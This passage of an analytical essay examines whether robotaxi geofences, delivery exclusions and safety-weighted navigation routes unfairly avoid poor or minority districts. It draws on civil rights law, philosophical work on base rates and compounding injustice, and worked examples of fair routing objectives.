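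A ban on refusal does little for people in places where no taxi drivers look for passengers. According to city data, yellow cabs picked up about 95% of their passengers in central Manhattan or at the airports. In 2013 New York, which already banned refusals, therefore introduced green cabs, which could answer street hails in the other boroughs and northern Manhattan but not in the busiest part of Manhattan.

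In a field test in Los Angeles, the transport researcher Anne Brown found in 2018 that Black riders were 73% more likely than white riders to have a taxi trip canceled. They also waited 6 to 15 minutes longer for taxis. The gaps were much smaller on Uber and Lyft. Brown also found that Lyft carried passengers in neighborhoods that were home to 99.8% of Los Angeles County's population. Driverless services should be compared with this near-complete coverage by human drivers.

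### Where robotaxis go

A robotaxi company offers rides only inside a geofence. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the area and conditions in which a car may drive itself, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Within those limits, the company chooses where to draw the geofence. It needs detailed maps, a depot for charging and cleaning, staff who can reach a stranded car, streets its software handles well, and enough customers to keep the cars busy.

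Any of these needs can leave a poor district outside the boundary when nobody has thought about crime. Comparing the boundary with census data shows who lacks the service, but not why. To find the reason, a regulator would need other evidence:

| Possible reason for a gap | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Permit | The regulator's approval ends at the same line |
| Road type | The company also leaves out similar roads in richer districts |
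| Mapping | The company opens the district soon after mapping it |
| Demand | Similar districts inside the boundary produce few trips |
| Crime | Company rules or incident reports name the danger, and similar districts with less crime get service |

No study or regulator appears to have shown that a robotaxi company left out a district because of its crime rate. But companies rarely publish the reasons for their boundaries, so this is weak evidence that none has done so. The public learned Amazon's reason for the Washington exclusion only after customers had complained and the city had investigated. A company could also include a district in its service area but send fewer cars there, so riders would wait longer even though the map showed no exclusion.

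The suspensions on record had other causes. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which stopped the service in every neighborhood at once. In December 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest US operator, paused its San Francisco service during a power cut after some of its cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road.

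Vandalism and unrest are more relevant to where driverless cars decline to go. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and set it on fire. In June 2025 people burned several Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Waymo moved its cars out of the area and stopped serving it. Before another round of protests the following weekend, it suspended service throughout Los Angeles and reduced it in several other cities. It restored service afterward.

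Waymo had good reasons to withdraw. Passengers can't count on a driverless car to force its way out of a crowd, and burning batteries give off toxic smoke. People who lived or worked downtown lost rides, but the company was responding to particular events, and suspending service across the whole city meant that rich districts lost it along with poor ones. A permanent geofence around districts with many car break-ins would be much harder to defend. These suspensions are evidence that robotaxi companies will withdraw when they expect damage, but not that they treat some neighborhoods as permanently unsafe.

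A 2024 California law, AB 1777, also lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area by sending the fleet an electronic geofence. From July 2026, the operator must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. The law is meant to keep cars away from fires, crashes and police operations, and does not give operators general permission to avoid places with a bad reputation.

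### What California's reports can reveal

Since 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission has required companies with permits for commercial driverless service to file quarterly reports. These cover where trips begin and end, distances driven, the availability of wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and service to "disadvantaged communities", which the state identifies mainly by pollution and poverty. Outsiders can use the reports to check a robotaxi company's coverage, which they could not do with Amazon's van routes.

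The rules require companies to report on service to poor areas but don't set a minimum number of trips there, and trip counts can mislead. Suppose three areas have 1,000 residents each. In the first, people request 100 rides and take 95. In the second, they request 100 but take only 40, because cars are slow to come and people give up. The third is outside the service boundary, so the app accepts no requests. A reader who saw only the trip totals of 95, 40 and 0 might conclude that demand falls from the first area to the third. Readers need the number of failed requests to see the problem in the second area, and even that number doesn't show unmet demand in the third, where people might want rides just as much.

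A regulator could estimate demand more accurately by combining completed trips with failed requests, waiting times and the dates the company changed its boundary. To estimate demand outside the boundary, it would need a survey or figures from ordinary ride-hailing.

### Why federal law seldom applies

No federal law requires a company to drive through every neighborhood, though several civil rights laws each cover part of the problem.

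The Fair Housing Act covers loans, insurance and services connected to a home's sale or rental. It can therefore apply to a chatbot that steers homebuyers by race, but not to a navigation app that directs traffic around their street or a retailer that delivers their parcels slowly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit.

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in public accommodations, which it defines as hotels, restaurants, gas stations and places of entertainment. Ordinary shops are not on the list, so an online retailer would have a strong argument that the law does not apply to it. The law may not cover a delivery-only pizza store either, because the definition of a restaurant refers to selling food to eat on the premises.

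A law from 1866, now known as Section 1981, guarantees people of all races the same right to make contracts. It can cover a taxi ride or a parcel delivery, but the customer must prove intentional discrimination. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, the customer must also show that they would have received the service but for their race. This is very difficult to prove when a company's rule is based on ZIP codes. In ZIP code 20019, for example, white residents got slow deliveries too, and Amazon had another explanation for its decision.

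Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to organizations that receive federal money, such as transit agencies. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also prohibited policies with an unjustified disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

### The federal retreat since 2025

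Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to eliminate it "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. Credit rules for lenders have changed in a similar way.

Housing policy is moving the same way. In March 2026 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, said that proposals from the Department of Housing and Urban Development would weaken protection against housing discrimination. The department cannot abolish disparate-impact claims by itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but with less help from the government.

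The executive order did not repeal any act of Congress or directly cancel state or local law. But it told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules, so those rules could also face challenges. Supporters of the order argue that disparate-impact liability pushes companies to balance outcomes by race to avoid lawsuits. Defenders of that liability answer that intent is almost impossible to prove when a company uses a neutral-looking rule and keeps its reasons private, and the delivery cases illustrate this well.

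The Domino's case shows how the federal retreat affects delivery customers. In 2000, the Justice Department resolved a complaint about discriminatory effect, and Domino's had to put its reasons for limiting delivery in writing. A customer with the same complaint in late 2026 could expect little interest from federal agencies unless there was evidence of intentional discrimination, and she would do better to turn to her city or state.

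### Washington's own law goes further

The District of Columbia has one of the broadest laws of this kind. Applied to a delivery exclusion, it works in four steps.

1. The business must be a public accommodation. The D.C. Code's *§ 2–1401.02. Definitions* (2023) includes anyone who provides a good or service to a person in the District, whether or not the provider has a physical location there or charges for it. The list also names "all public conveyances operated on land", a phrase that plainly covers taxis and would seem to cover robotaxis.
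2. The customer must have a protected trait. Under the D.C. Code's *§ 2–1402.31. Prohibitions*, a business may not deny anyone full and equal enjoyment of its services, even indirectly, for a reason based on race, source of income or place of residence, among other traits.
3. Intent is not always necessary. The D.C. Code's *§ 2–1402.68. Effects clause* makes a practice unlawful if it has the effect of violating the law.
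4. The business can defend an unintended effect by proving business necessity. The D.C. Code's *§ 2–1401.03. Exceptions* makes this hard. The company has to show that it could not conduct its business otherwise, and higher costs, efficiency and stereotypes about a group do not count.

On this reading, Amazon would have had a weak case. It gave people a worse service because of their ZIP code, which is a place of residence. It would have struggled to prove that its business was impossible without the exclusion, because it had served the area with its own vans before June 2022 and stopped excluding it in April 2026.

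Amazon could have replied that it acted because of the attacks, and that the addresses only showed where they had happened. It could also have argued that a literal reading would threaten almost every delivery boundary. A restaurant that delivers only within two miles also treats people differently because of where they live, and a court would probably hesitate to call that discrimination. Because the city sued for deception, no judge had to settle the question. Schwalb's office did not explain why it chose that claim, but a case about undisclosed facts was much easier to prove.

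The law fits route planners less well than delivery fleets because it mainly covers refusals of service. A navigation company that gives free directions in Washington seems to meet the definition of a public accommodation. But if its app steers pedestrians away from Anacostia, residents there can still use the app like everyone else. A shopkeeper in Anacostia loses passing trade because of the directions the company gives other people, but the company has not refused her a service.

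Even a broad law depends on enforcement. In 2023, the Equal Rights Center testified that the city's human rights office refused to use disparate impact in housing cases, although both local and federal law allowed it. Housing complaints often took one to three years. If the office was reluctant to look at effects in housing, where the legal theory is well established, it would have been unlikely to take up a first case about delivery routes or robotaxi boundaries.

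Plaintiffs may keep using consumer protection law instead. In 2025 the Equal Rights Center sued Meta, Facebook's owner, claiming that its software showed college advertisements differently to Black and white users. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* let the case go ahead under the same consumer protection act that Schwalb used against Amazon. The order means a company in Washington can face a consumer case over how its software treats different groups, as well as over what it tells consumers, though it did not establish that Meta had broken the law.

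## When is avoiding a place prudent, and when is it unfair?

Amazon settled the Washington case before any court decided whether attacks on drivers justified its withdrawal from two ZIP codes. A company in that position can defend itself with a short argument, and a pedestrian choosing a way home could use the same one:

1. This place carries a higher risk of serious harm than others.
2. People may protect themselves from such a risk, and firms sometimes have to protect their users and workers from it.
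3. Staying away from a place wrongs nobody who lives there.
4. Staying away is therefore permissible.

The conclusion follows if all three claims are true. They are often true of one frightened person on one night, but are much harder to establish for a company whose rule covers a whole district for years.

### Twelve times a small risk

People who call a place dangerous often cite a ratio as evidence. Armour (1994), in *Race Ipsa Loquitur*, uses the name "Intelligent Bayesian" for someone who likewise cites crime statistics to defend fear of a group. Armour (1997), in *Negrophobia and Reasonable Racism*, imagines a woman at a cash machine on a rainy night who shoots a young Black man as he reaches into his coat for his wallet. Her lawyer could point out that Black people made up 12% of the US population but 62% of armed robbery arrests, an arrest rate about twelve times everyone else's.

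Armour questions what this proves, even if the police are unbiased. If one drawer holds 1 red marble and 999 green ones, and another holds 12 red and 988 green, the second has twelve times as many red marbles, but almost 99% of its marbles are green. In 1994, the number of Black men arrested for violent crimes equaled 1.86% of the Black male population, which includes arrests for bar fights and domestic violence. If there were a 2% chance that a man entering a cash machine lobby was an attacker, and fifty women in that situation each shot the man who walked in, 49 of the men shot would be innocent on average.

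Even 2% is far too high an estimate of the risk in a single encounter, because it covers a whole year. A man who robs one stranger in a year walks past thousands of others without robbing them.

Relative risk can also make a street seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose the risk of being robbed is 1 in a million on a walk down one street and 12 in a million on a walk down another. The second risk is twelve times as high, but somebody who walked down that street every night for a year would still have only a 0.4% chance of being robbed. A decision about one walk should weigh the difference of 11 in a million against the inconvenience of going another way. That difference might justify two extra minutes of walking, but few people would accept forty.

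Small risks add up for workers who make many trips. In the earlier example, drivers are assaulted on 2 of every 10,000 trips into the district, compared with 1 in 10,000 elsewhere. A driver who makes 2,000 trips a year into the district has about a 33% chance of being assaulted at least once that year, compared with 18% for the same number of trips elsewhere. Anyone who cites a risk should therefore say who faces it and over what period.

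Armour also warns against double counting. If race predicts robbery only because it stands in for poverty, a walker who has already accounted for a neighborhood's poverty learns nothing more from the race of the person behind her. A safety score can contain the same error. For example, the language models' penalty for Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles was larger than crime and income could explain.

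### What it costs to ignore a base rate

Gendler (2011) argues in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* that ignoring crime statistics altogether, as these problems might tempt a designer to do, leaves people with less accurate beliefs. In an example Gendler takes from a CIA manual, 85% of the fighter jets in an area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. A pilot who identifies jets correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian one. Out of 100 jets, he would call 29 Cambodian and be right about only 12 of them, so the chance that this one is Cambodian is 41%. Most people guess well over 50% because they overlook the base rate, which is how common Cambodian jets are among all the jets in the area.

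Sometimes people reject a base rate for moral reasons. Gendler describes experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues on insurance premiums for different neighborhoods. Most participants accepted premiums based on risk when race wasn't mentioned, but rejected them when told that the risk correlated with the neighborhoods' racial makeup. Gendler allows that a person could know the figures and still ignore them when setting premiums, to spread the costs of racial inequality more evenly. But associations between race and crime come to mind automatically, and suppressing them takes mental effort. Gendler concludes that as long as crime rates differ between racial groups, it seems impossible to be "both rational and equitable."

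A base rate should change a rational person's estimate of a risk, but it should change her behavior only if the new estimate makes a different action better, and in many everyday decisions it doesn't. Suppose a walker would take a five-minute detour only to avoid a risk above 50 in a million. She can believe that one street has a risk of 1 in a million and another 12 in a million, and still walk down both.

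Philosophers have also challenged Gendler's psychology. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) argues that people can arrange their surroundings to keep their stored associations from becoming active. *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* disputes what Gendler calls "the sad conclusion."

Knowledge is easier to separate from action in ordinary software than in a language model. A map company can store crime figures for every street and use them to warn drivers about one junction, but leave the figures out of its routing. A language model's answers may still depend on a neighborhood's name even when the prompt includes the area's true crime rank.

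A base rate is also a poor substitute for better evidence that is easy to get. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few Black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were Black, so the base rate supported her guess. But Franklin, unlike the attendants, was not wearing a uniform. A dispatcher who relies on the crime rate of a whole ZIP code may be making a similar mistake if the company's own records show the street and hour of every attack.

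### Is there a milder way to be safe?

How sure someone should be before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be. Armour gives the example of a bad-tempered Rottweiler that he chained up three hours ago. At bedtime he assumes the dog is still chained, because if he is wrong he will only have to spend fifteen minutes hosing down the garden furniture. But if his sister's one-year-old wants to play in the yard, he goes out and checks, even though the dog is no more likely to be loose.

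The police can make the same kind of error with people. Armour recounts the case of a Black woman, five months pregnant, who was waiting near Times Square for her husband to bring the car. Officers arrested her for loitering for prostitution and strip-searched her. Armour argues that even if statistics gave the officer's guess some support, acting on it in that way was outrageous when he could have asked her a question first.

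Armour thinks cabdrivers and shopkeepers should accept a small extra risk rather than turn Black customers away. Society already accepts more road deaths in return for higher speed limits, and it lets teenagers drive although they cause far more than their share of crashes. But people who use fast roads get some of the benefit along with the risk, whereas a cabdriver who takes a dangerous fare bears the risk while much of the benefit goes to the passenger and to the city, which becomes fairer. This is a good argument for making companies and cities pay for drivers' protection, but a weaker one for telling drivers to put up with the danger.

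US law requires employers to protect workers from recognized, serious hazards, but leaving a district is only one way to do that. Suppose a delivery company makes 40,000 trips a year into a district and has eight carjackings. Six happen on the 10,000 trips after dark and two on the 30,000 trips in daylight.

| Measure | Expected carjackings a year | Workers attacked | What residents lose |
|---|---|---|---|
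| No change | 8 | 8 | Nothing |
| Deliver only in daylight | 2.7 | 2.7 | Evening delivery |
| Send two workers after dark, which halves attacks there | 5 | 8 | Nothing |
| Stop delivering | 0 | 0 | All delivery |

Moving the evening trips to daytime prevents two thirds of the carjackings, as long as the robbers do not change their hours too. Sending workers in pairs reduces the number of workers attacked only if it cuts attacks by more than half, because each attack on a pair has two victims.

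The company could also warn drivers about particular streets and let them skip a stop that looks dangerous. This harms residents least, but it fails if drivers lose pay for every parcel they bring back.

Changing the hours reschedules about 1,900 deliveries for each carjacking it prevents. Withdrawing completely after that would cancel 15,000 deliveries for each further carjacking prevented. Whether that is too many is a matter of judgment, and a company would have more reason to leave if the robbers were shooting drivers than if they were only taking vans. But a company that has never tried the milder measures can't claim that it had to withdraw.

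### A million detours

The claim that avoidance wrongs nobody is most plausible when one person avoids a place once. If 3% of passers-by go into a corner shop and spend $8 each, a walker who chooses another street costs the shop 24 cents on average, which the owner will never notice. But if 1,000 people a day used to pass the shop and a navigation app sends 400 of them another way, the shop loses $96 a day, or about $35,000 a year.

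Avoiding a place is an aggregation problem, in which acts that seem harmless one at a time do serious harm together. The harm can come suddenly, as when a bus company keeps running a half-empty route for years and then cancels it after a few more passengers leave. Avoidance can also spread a bad reputation, since a person who sees thousands of others avoid a district may take that as evidence against it.

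When 400 strangers happen to choose the same detour, it is hard to say who is responsible for the combined effect, because nobody chose it. But if an app sends 400 people a day on that detour, its designers chose the combined effect, or at least wrote the rule that produced it. They cannot excuse that one decision by pointing out that each detour has a trivial effect.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar point about driverless cars in Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*. Himmelreich, who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, came to think that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk, raise harder questions than the rare emergencies that dominated much of the debate, in which a car must choose whom to kill. In his words, "Algorithms become policy," since one impatient driver affects a few pedestrians, but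 the same behavior in software affects people at every crosswalk the cars use.

Engineers could let driverless cars learn from human drivers, but the cars would then copy human habits, including unfair ones. Himmelreich cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that the Black pedestrians waited a third longer. The same concern applies to safety judgments about places. A taxi driver who avoids one corner at night inconveniences a few people, while a fleet-wide rule against stopping there leaves the corner without the service. Himmelreich thinks a city or a society has to agree on such questions, because the answers affect everyone in it.

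Still, a large loss is not necessarily unfair. If a better shop opened across the street and drew the same 400 passers-by, the owner would lose just as much money and would have no right to complain. Anyone who objects to the app has to explain how losing customers to its detours differs from losing them to a competitor.

### What would make avoidance wrong?

Disrespect may explain why avoiding a place can be unfair. Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that some common forms of discrimination wrong people by failing to respect their equality or autonomy. Armour similarly objects that predicting violence from a man's race treats him as a predictable object and ignores his capacity to choose.

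Predicting risk accurately does not require disrespecting anyone. An analyst can regard every resident of a district as her equal and still estimate, correctly, that 2 in 10,000 trips there end in an assault. Her estimate implies nothing about any particular resident, and some of the attackers may live elsewhere. This is a convincing defense of the estimate, but a weaker defense of a company that gives the residents' losses no weight when it decides what to do. In *You are not worth the risk*, Scholes (2014) considers employers who judge job applicants by traits such as the neighborhood they live in, which the law often allows. Under most theories of discrimination, there is little wrong with this, but Scholes argues that it may degrade applicants and is likely to restrict their freedom.

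In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Deborah Hellman (2020) argues that acting on accurate data can be wrong because of the history behind it. She describes a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her. The higher price accurately reflects her risk, since abuse victims are more likely to die during the policy. But the insurer uses the abuse as its reason and makes the victim worse off, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. An employer can do the same by rejecting an applicant whose skills are poor because the state unjustly underfunded her school.

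A company that avoids a formerly redlined district may compound injustice too, if the old refusal of credit contributed to the poverty and crime that the company now cites. This link is hard to prove for any one district. Hellman does not require certainty, but says the reason against acting is weaker when the link is less likely. Other reasons can also outweigh it. A woman in danger from an abusive partner may leave him, even if his violence comes from abuse he suffered himself. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) draws on a 1969 court case that set a similar limit. The court struck down a seniority system that kept Black paper workers out of better jobs, but its reasoning, as Hellman quotes it, made an exception for effects that "safety and efficiency require."

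Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a wealthy Black woman who recently immigrated from Africa loses an opportunity because of a generalization about Black Americans. She has suffered little of the injustice behind the generalization, so the decision compounds little injustice against her, yet it seems just as objectionable. The same is true of someone who moved into an avoided district last month and can't get a parcel delivered.

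Eidelson argues that much of the harm comes from the pattern of disadvantage that such decisions maintain. When disadvantage follows race, people start to use race as a sign of other things, and those they exclude have less reason to develop skills that nobody will reward. Segregation adds to the harm because neighbors and relatives lose opportunities together. Even perfectly accurate predictions make this worse because they direct benefits to people who already have advantages, and this would be true even if the pattern had arisen innocently.

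The objection depends on consequences. Eidelson notes that if a bank relaxed its standards and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the change might do more harm than good. Similarly, if a city forced a delivery company to serve a dangerous street without added protection, more drivers might be injured and the street's reputation might get worse.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also focuses on harm. According to Ferracioli's review of *Born Free and Equal?*, he defends a "desert-prioritarian" account of wrongful discrimination, which gives more weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off and adjusts for what people deserve. On such a view, slow delivery is a weightier harm for a resident with no car and no shops nearby than for one who can drive to a mall.

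In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a neutral rule is not unjust merely because it burdens one group more. People who lose one benefit may still have a fair share overall, and group averages hide differences between members. He also raises the leveling-down objection to strict equality. For example, a company could make its service equal by ending fast delivery for the whole city, but this would help nobody in the excluded district.

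For decisions about places, harm and patterned inequality explain more than disrespect or history do. They explain why residents, including newcomers, may have a complaint against an app whose designers bear them no ill will. They also explain how the app differs from a better shop that draws customers away. Competition takes customers from shops in every kind of district and usually gives shoppers something in return, while crime-based detours take business mainly from districts that are already poor. But an objection based on harm needs evidence of harm, so it is weak if a detour barely harms a district, even one that is poor and mostly Black.

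### A walker, a fleet and a default setting

A woman walking home alone at midnight can fairly take the longer, brighter street without having to justify her choice by calculating the risk. She bears that risk herself, an attack could ruin her life, and avoiding the darker street does almost no harm to its residents.

Her position is less clear if she crosses the road to avoid a particular Black man. The legal scholar Suzanna Sherry defended doing so because she would rather be "snubbed than raped." Armour replies that Sherry treats both harms as certain, when the insult to him is certain but the risk to her is extremely remote. The aggregation problem also arises here in another form, since the man may see women cross to avoid him every evening even if each does so only once. Because crossing takes so little effort, even a remote risk may seem worth avoiding, and she may have no time to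 learn more about him. Choosing the brighter street before she meets anyone gives her most of the protection without insulting anyone.

The fleet operator with eight carjackings has a strong reason to act, since its workers run the risk on its orders. It may reasonably pause deliveries for a few days while it works out where and when the attacks happened. It should then limit deliveries first at the times and on the streets where the risk is concentrated, and withdraw further only if attacks continue. The operator would struggle to justify permanently excluding the whole district based on an incident count that nobody outside the company can check.

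Competition makes the better choice harder. Hellman points out that an insurer that stops charging abuse victims more may lose customers to rivals that still do, so it may take a law to make all insurers change. A delivery company that pays for extra protection in one district has the same problem if its competitors leave. A city could require all delivery companies to serve the district, or it could help pay for the protection.

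A default setting in a map used by millions is the hardest of the three to defend. Suppose it diverts a million walks a year around a district, adding three minutes to each and cutting the risk of robbery per walk from 12 in a million to 1 in a million. That prevents 11 robberies a year but adds 50,000 hours of walking, or about 4,500 hours for each robbery prevented, which is more than two years of full-time work. Some users would accept that tradeoff and others would not, but most will never learn that the app chose a longer route for safety. If each detour also costs local shops 24 cents, the district loses $240,000 a year.

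Avoidance is much easier to justify when officials have documented repeated attacks on one road, as in Nyanga, and a good alternative exists. The danger is large and specific, and the map can avoid the road without avoiding the neighborhood. More often, a district has somewhat more crime than its neighbors. The company could then leave avoidance off by default and let users turn it on, which respects the choice of the midnight walker, who has good reason to do so. But if 400,000 of those million walks still go around the district, its shops lose $96,000 a year, so the company would have to track the total number of detours even if users had chosen every one.

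## How can an objective avoid harm without excluding people?

A company that wants to protect its users without emptying a district has to write both aims into the formula that picks its routes. Most safety planners start from the same weighted sum:

cost = travel time + weight × risk to the user

A safety objective usually counts only one kind of danger, and only danger to the user. It often rates a whole district at once, and it gives odd results where data is scarce. A designer can fix these faults one at a time, but each fix creates a new problem.

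### Measuring every harm in minutes

A detour around a street with robberies is usually longer than the direct route, and more driving means more crashes. A planner that counts only crime treats those extra miles as harmless. The repair is to add up all the harms in the same unit as travel time:

cost = travel time + Σ (probability of harm × severity in minutes)

The sum covers everyone the trip could hurt, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

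Good figures exist for crashes, but there is no comparable national rate per trip for attacks on drivers. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. But the rate was also lower in the first half of 2025 (1.05) than in the year as a whole, so the full-year figure is safer to use.

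Suppose a driver can take a direct road where robbers sometimes attack cars, or a detour that has no attacks but is 3 miles and 6 minutes longer. The death rate below is real, but the severities are assumptions:

- A death costs 20 million minutes, or about 38 years of life.
- Crash injuries add as much harm per mile as crash deaths do.
- An attack costs 300,000 minutes on average, or about seven months, allowing for a small chance of death and a larger one of lasting injury.

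At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, each mile driven takes an expected 0.22 minutes of life through fatal crashes, and counting injuries doubles that to 0.44. The 3 extra miles therefore add an expected loss of 1.32 minutes. Dividing this by the 300,000 minutes lost per attack gives a break-even point of 4.4 attacks per million trips. If the direct road has fewer attacks than that, the detour does more harm than it prevents.

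The detour also takes 6 minutes of the driver's time, which brings its total penalty to 7.32 minutes and raises the break-even point to 24.4 attacks per million trips. Between 4.4 and 24.4, the detour reduces harm but takes more time than the reduction is worth, so the planner chooses it only above 24.4.

The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If an attack counts for twice as much, both halve. If the detour follows roads with half the average crash risk, the lower threshold falls to 2.2. Some of the crash risk also falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who gain nothing from the detour.

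One objection is that nobody can say how many minutes an assault is worth. A victim may also suffer more from a deliberate attack than from an accident that causes the same injury. Galbrun and colleagues avoided fixing an exchange rate between time and safety by showing pedestrians a short list of routes. That works for people who will read the list, but a navigation app or dispatcher usually has to pick one route, and that choice implies an exchange rate even if nobody states it. A company that sends drivers on this 7.3-minute detour to avoid 1 attack in a million trips is acting as if preventing an attack is worth at least 7.3 million minutes, or about 14 years, of driving time. If the company publishes that figure, people can at least challenge it.

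### Penalizing the hazard instead of the district

A planner with the right units can still spread one street's danger over a whole neighborhood. To prevent this, the designer can attach each penalty to something a person could go and check, such as an unlit path, a blind corner or a robbery on a known date. Each penalty also gets an expiry date:

cost = travel time + Σ (probability × severity), counting only hazards on the route that have not expired

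Waze's "Avoid difficult intersections" option, described in *Enable This Waze Feature For A Safer Drive* (Bonnett, 2026), partly works this way. Volunteer map editors tag junctions in their own area for faults such as terrible visibility, missing street signs or a dangerous blind corner. Slow traffic alone is not a reason to tag a junction. Drivers who turn the option on get routes that favor junctions with traffic signals and good visibility, though the trip is slightly longer. The tag describes the junction, not the people who live around it, and a city can remove the reason for the tag by installing a signal.

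Limiting a penalty to the dangerous place and hours can make it much more precise. Suppose robbers attack people at night in one unlit underpass, in a district with 20 streets. A year-round penalty on the whole district covers 20 × 24 × 365 = 175,200 street-hours. A penalty on the underpass alone, for the 10 darkest hours of each day over 90 days, covers 900 street-hours, or about 0.5% as many. After 90 days the penalty ends unless someone confirms that the underpass is still dark or that the attacks have continued. Without an expiry date, a street can stay penalized for years because nobody remembers to check it.

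Penalties limited to specific hazards can still divert people from a whole district. If a city has left thirty street lamps broken in a poor district, thirty accurate penalties will turn walkers away almost as thoroughly as a penalty on the whole district would. The route planner's operator can give the city a list of lamps to repair, but the district will keep losing passers-by until the city acts. A district with few volunteer editors will also have fewer tagged junctions, so drivers there get less protection from dangerous ones.

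### A minimum service for every zone

Because accurate penalties can still isolate a district, the objective also has to count what the district loses. Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, translate several theories of justice into rules for a mobile robot. If c(z) is the number of visits the robot makes to zone z, three of the rules are:

- Service floor: c(z) must exceed a set minimum in the chosen zones.
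- Worst-off first: make the smallest c(z) as large as possible.
- Diminishing returns: maximize Σ g(c(z)), where g rises more slowly as c(z) grows, so an extra visit counts for more in a zone that has few.

The rules lead to quite different results. Suppose a delivery company's drivers work 300 days a year, with a combined 6,000 minutes of driver time a day. A delivery takes 5 minutes in zone A and 10 in zone B, and each zone orders 800 parcels a day. Drivers suffer 1 assault per 100,000 deliveries in A and 4 in B. All these figures are assumptions.

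| Rule | Deliveries in A | Deliveries in B | Total | Assaults a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost per parcel | 800 (100%) | 200 (25%) | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| Diminishing returns (logarithm) | 600 (75%) | 300 (38%) | 900 | 5.4 |
| Floor of 40% of orders | 560 (70%) | 320 (40%) | 880 | 5.5 |
| Worst-off zone first | 400 (50%) | 400 (50%) | 800 | 6.0 |

Under the cost rule, drivers serve all of A and spend any remaining time in B. If A ordered 1,200 parcels a day, B would get nothing. The floor gives B another 120 deliveries and takes 240 from A, because each delivery in B takes as long as two in A. The company could avoid cutting A's deliveries by paying for 20 more hours of driver time a day, which would cover all of A's orders and 40% of B's.

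A company might prefer to put a reward for serving B into the objective, but a fixed reward works badly. If each delivery in B counts as 1.9 deliveries in A, nothing changes, because deliveries in B still add less to the objective per minute. At 2.1, drivers spend all their time in B, which gets 600 deliveries while A gets none. Giving each additional delivery in a zone less weight than the last avoids this jump, but the result depends on the function used. A logarithm splits driver time equally between the zones. A square root, which Brandão and colleagues give as an example, produces 800 deliveries in A and 200 in B, the same as the cost rule.

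The most serious problem with floors is the increase in assaults, shown in the last column of the table. This floor adds 0.7 assaults a year, or about seven in a decade, on drivers who did not write the rule. If the company kept the floor and also held assaults at 4.8 a year, it would have to cut zone A to 320 deliveries as well. Both zones would then get 40% of what they ordered, and 20 hours of driver time would go unused every day.

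Those hours would be better spent on protection. A minimum service standard can specify a result, such as delivering a parcel within two days, and let the company choose the method, such as lockers, daylight runs or pairs of workers. The standard also needs an exception for a recent danger with a recorded date and a limit on the risk to any one driver. Sometimes a company will be unable to meet the standard within that limit. The company or the city then has to pay for more protection or admit that the standard is not being met.

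For driverless taxis, Brandão and colleagues suggest a minimum standard for waiting times, so that every part of a city gets a fair level of service. They also consider fares that rise with an area's crime rate. These might accurately reflect the insurer's costs, but residents who already live with more crime would pay more.

A minimum number of pedestrians on every street would be much harder to defend, because the planner would be sending its users past a danger for the benefit of shops. A charge for each diverted walk is gentler:

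cost of a detour = extra travel time + remaining harm + loss to the places it avoids

In the earlier example, each walker who went elsewhere cost a corner shop 24 cents. If an hour is worth $20, that loss equals 0.72 minutes. If an attack counts as 300,000 minutes, charging a detour for that loss would raise its break-even point by 2.4 attacks per million walks. This would rule out detours with trivial benefits but not ones around a serious danger. But if walkers in a poor district spend half as much, the district would get half as much protection from detours. A designer could avoid this by charging the same amount for each lost visitor everywhere.

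### What fair routing has achieved in simulation

Brandão and colleagues used census data to simulate a drone searching for disaster victims in Oxford, England. The drone made a single flight from a base in the city center, where many students live. When it searched the area around its base thoroughly, more than half of the people it found were aged 20 to 24, although that group makes up about 15% of the city's population. Older people, who may need help sooner, mostly live farther out.

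The researchers then searched for flight paths with the best trade-offs between finding many people and matching the city's mix of ages. On these paths, 17 to 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24. One path found slightly more people than the thorough search, so the original plan had been both less fair and less efficient. Beyond that path, matching the city's ages more closely meant finding fewer people, and no path matched them exactly.

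Requiring equal numbers of men and women led the drone to find fewer of both than a rule that matched the city's actual proportions. Optimizing the path for ethnicity still left it unbalanced by age and gender. A planner can therefore satisfy one definition of fairness and fail another, so somebody has to decide which one matters for the task.
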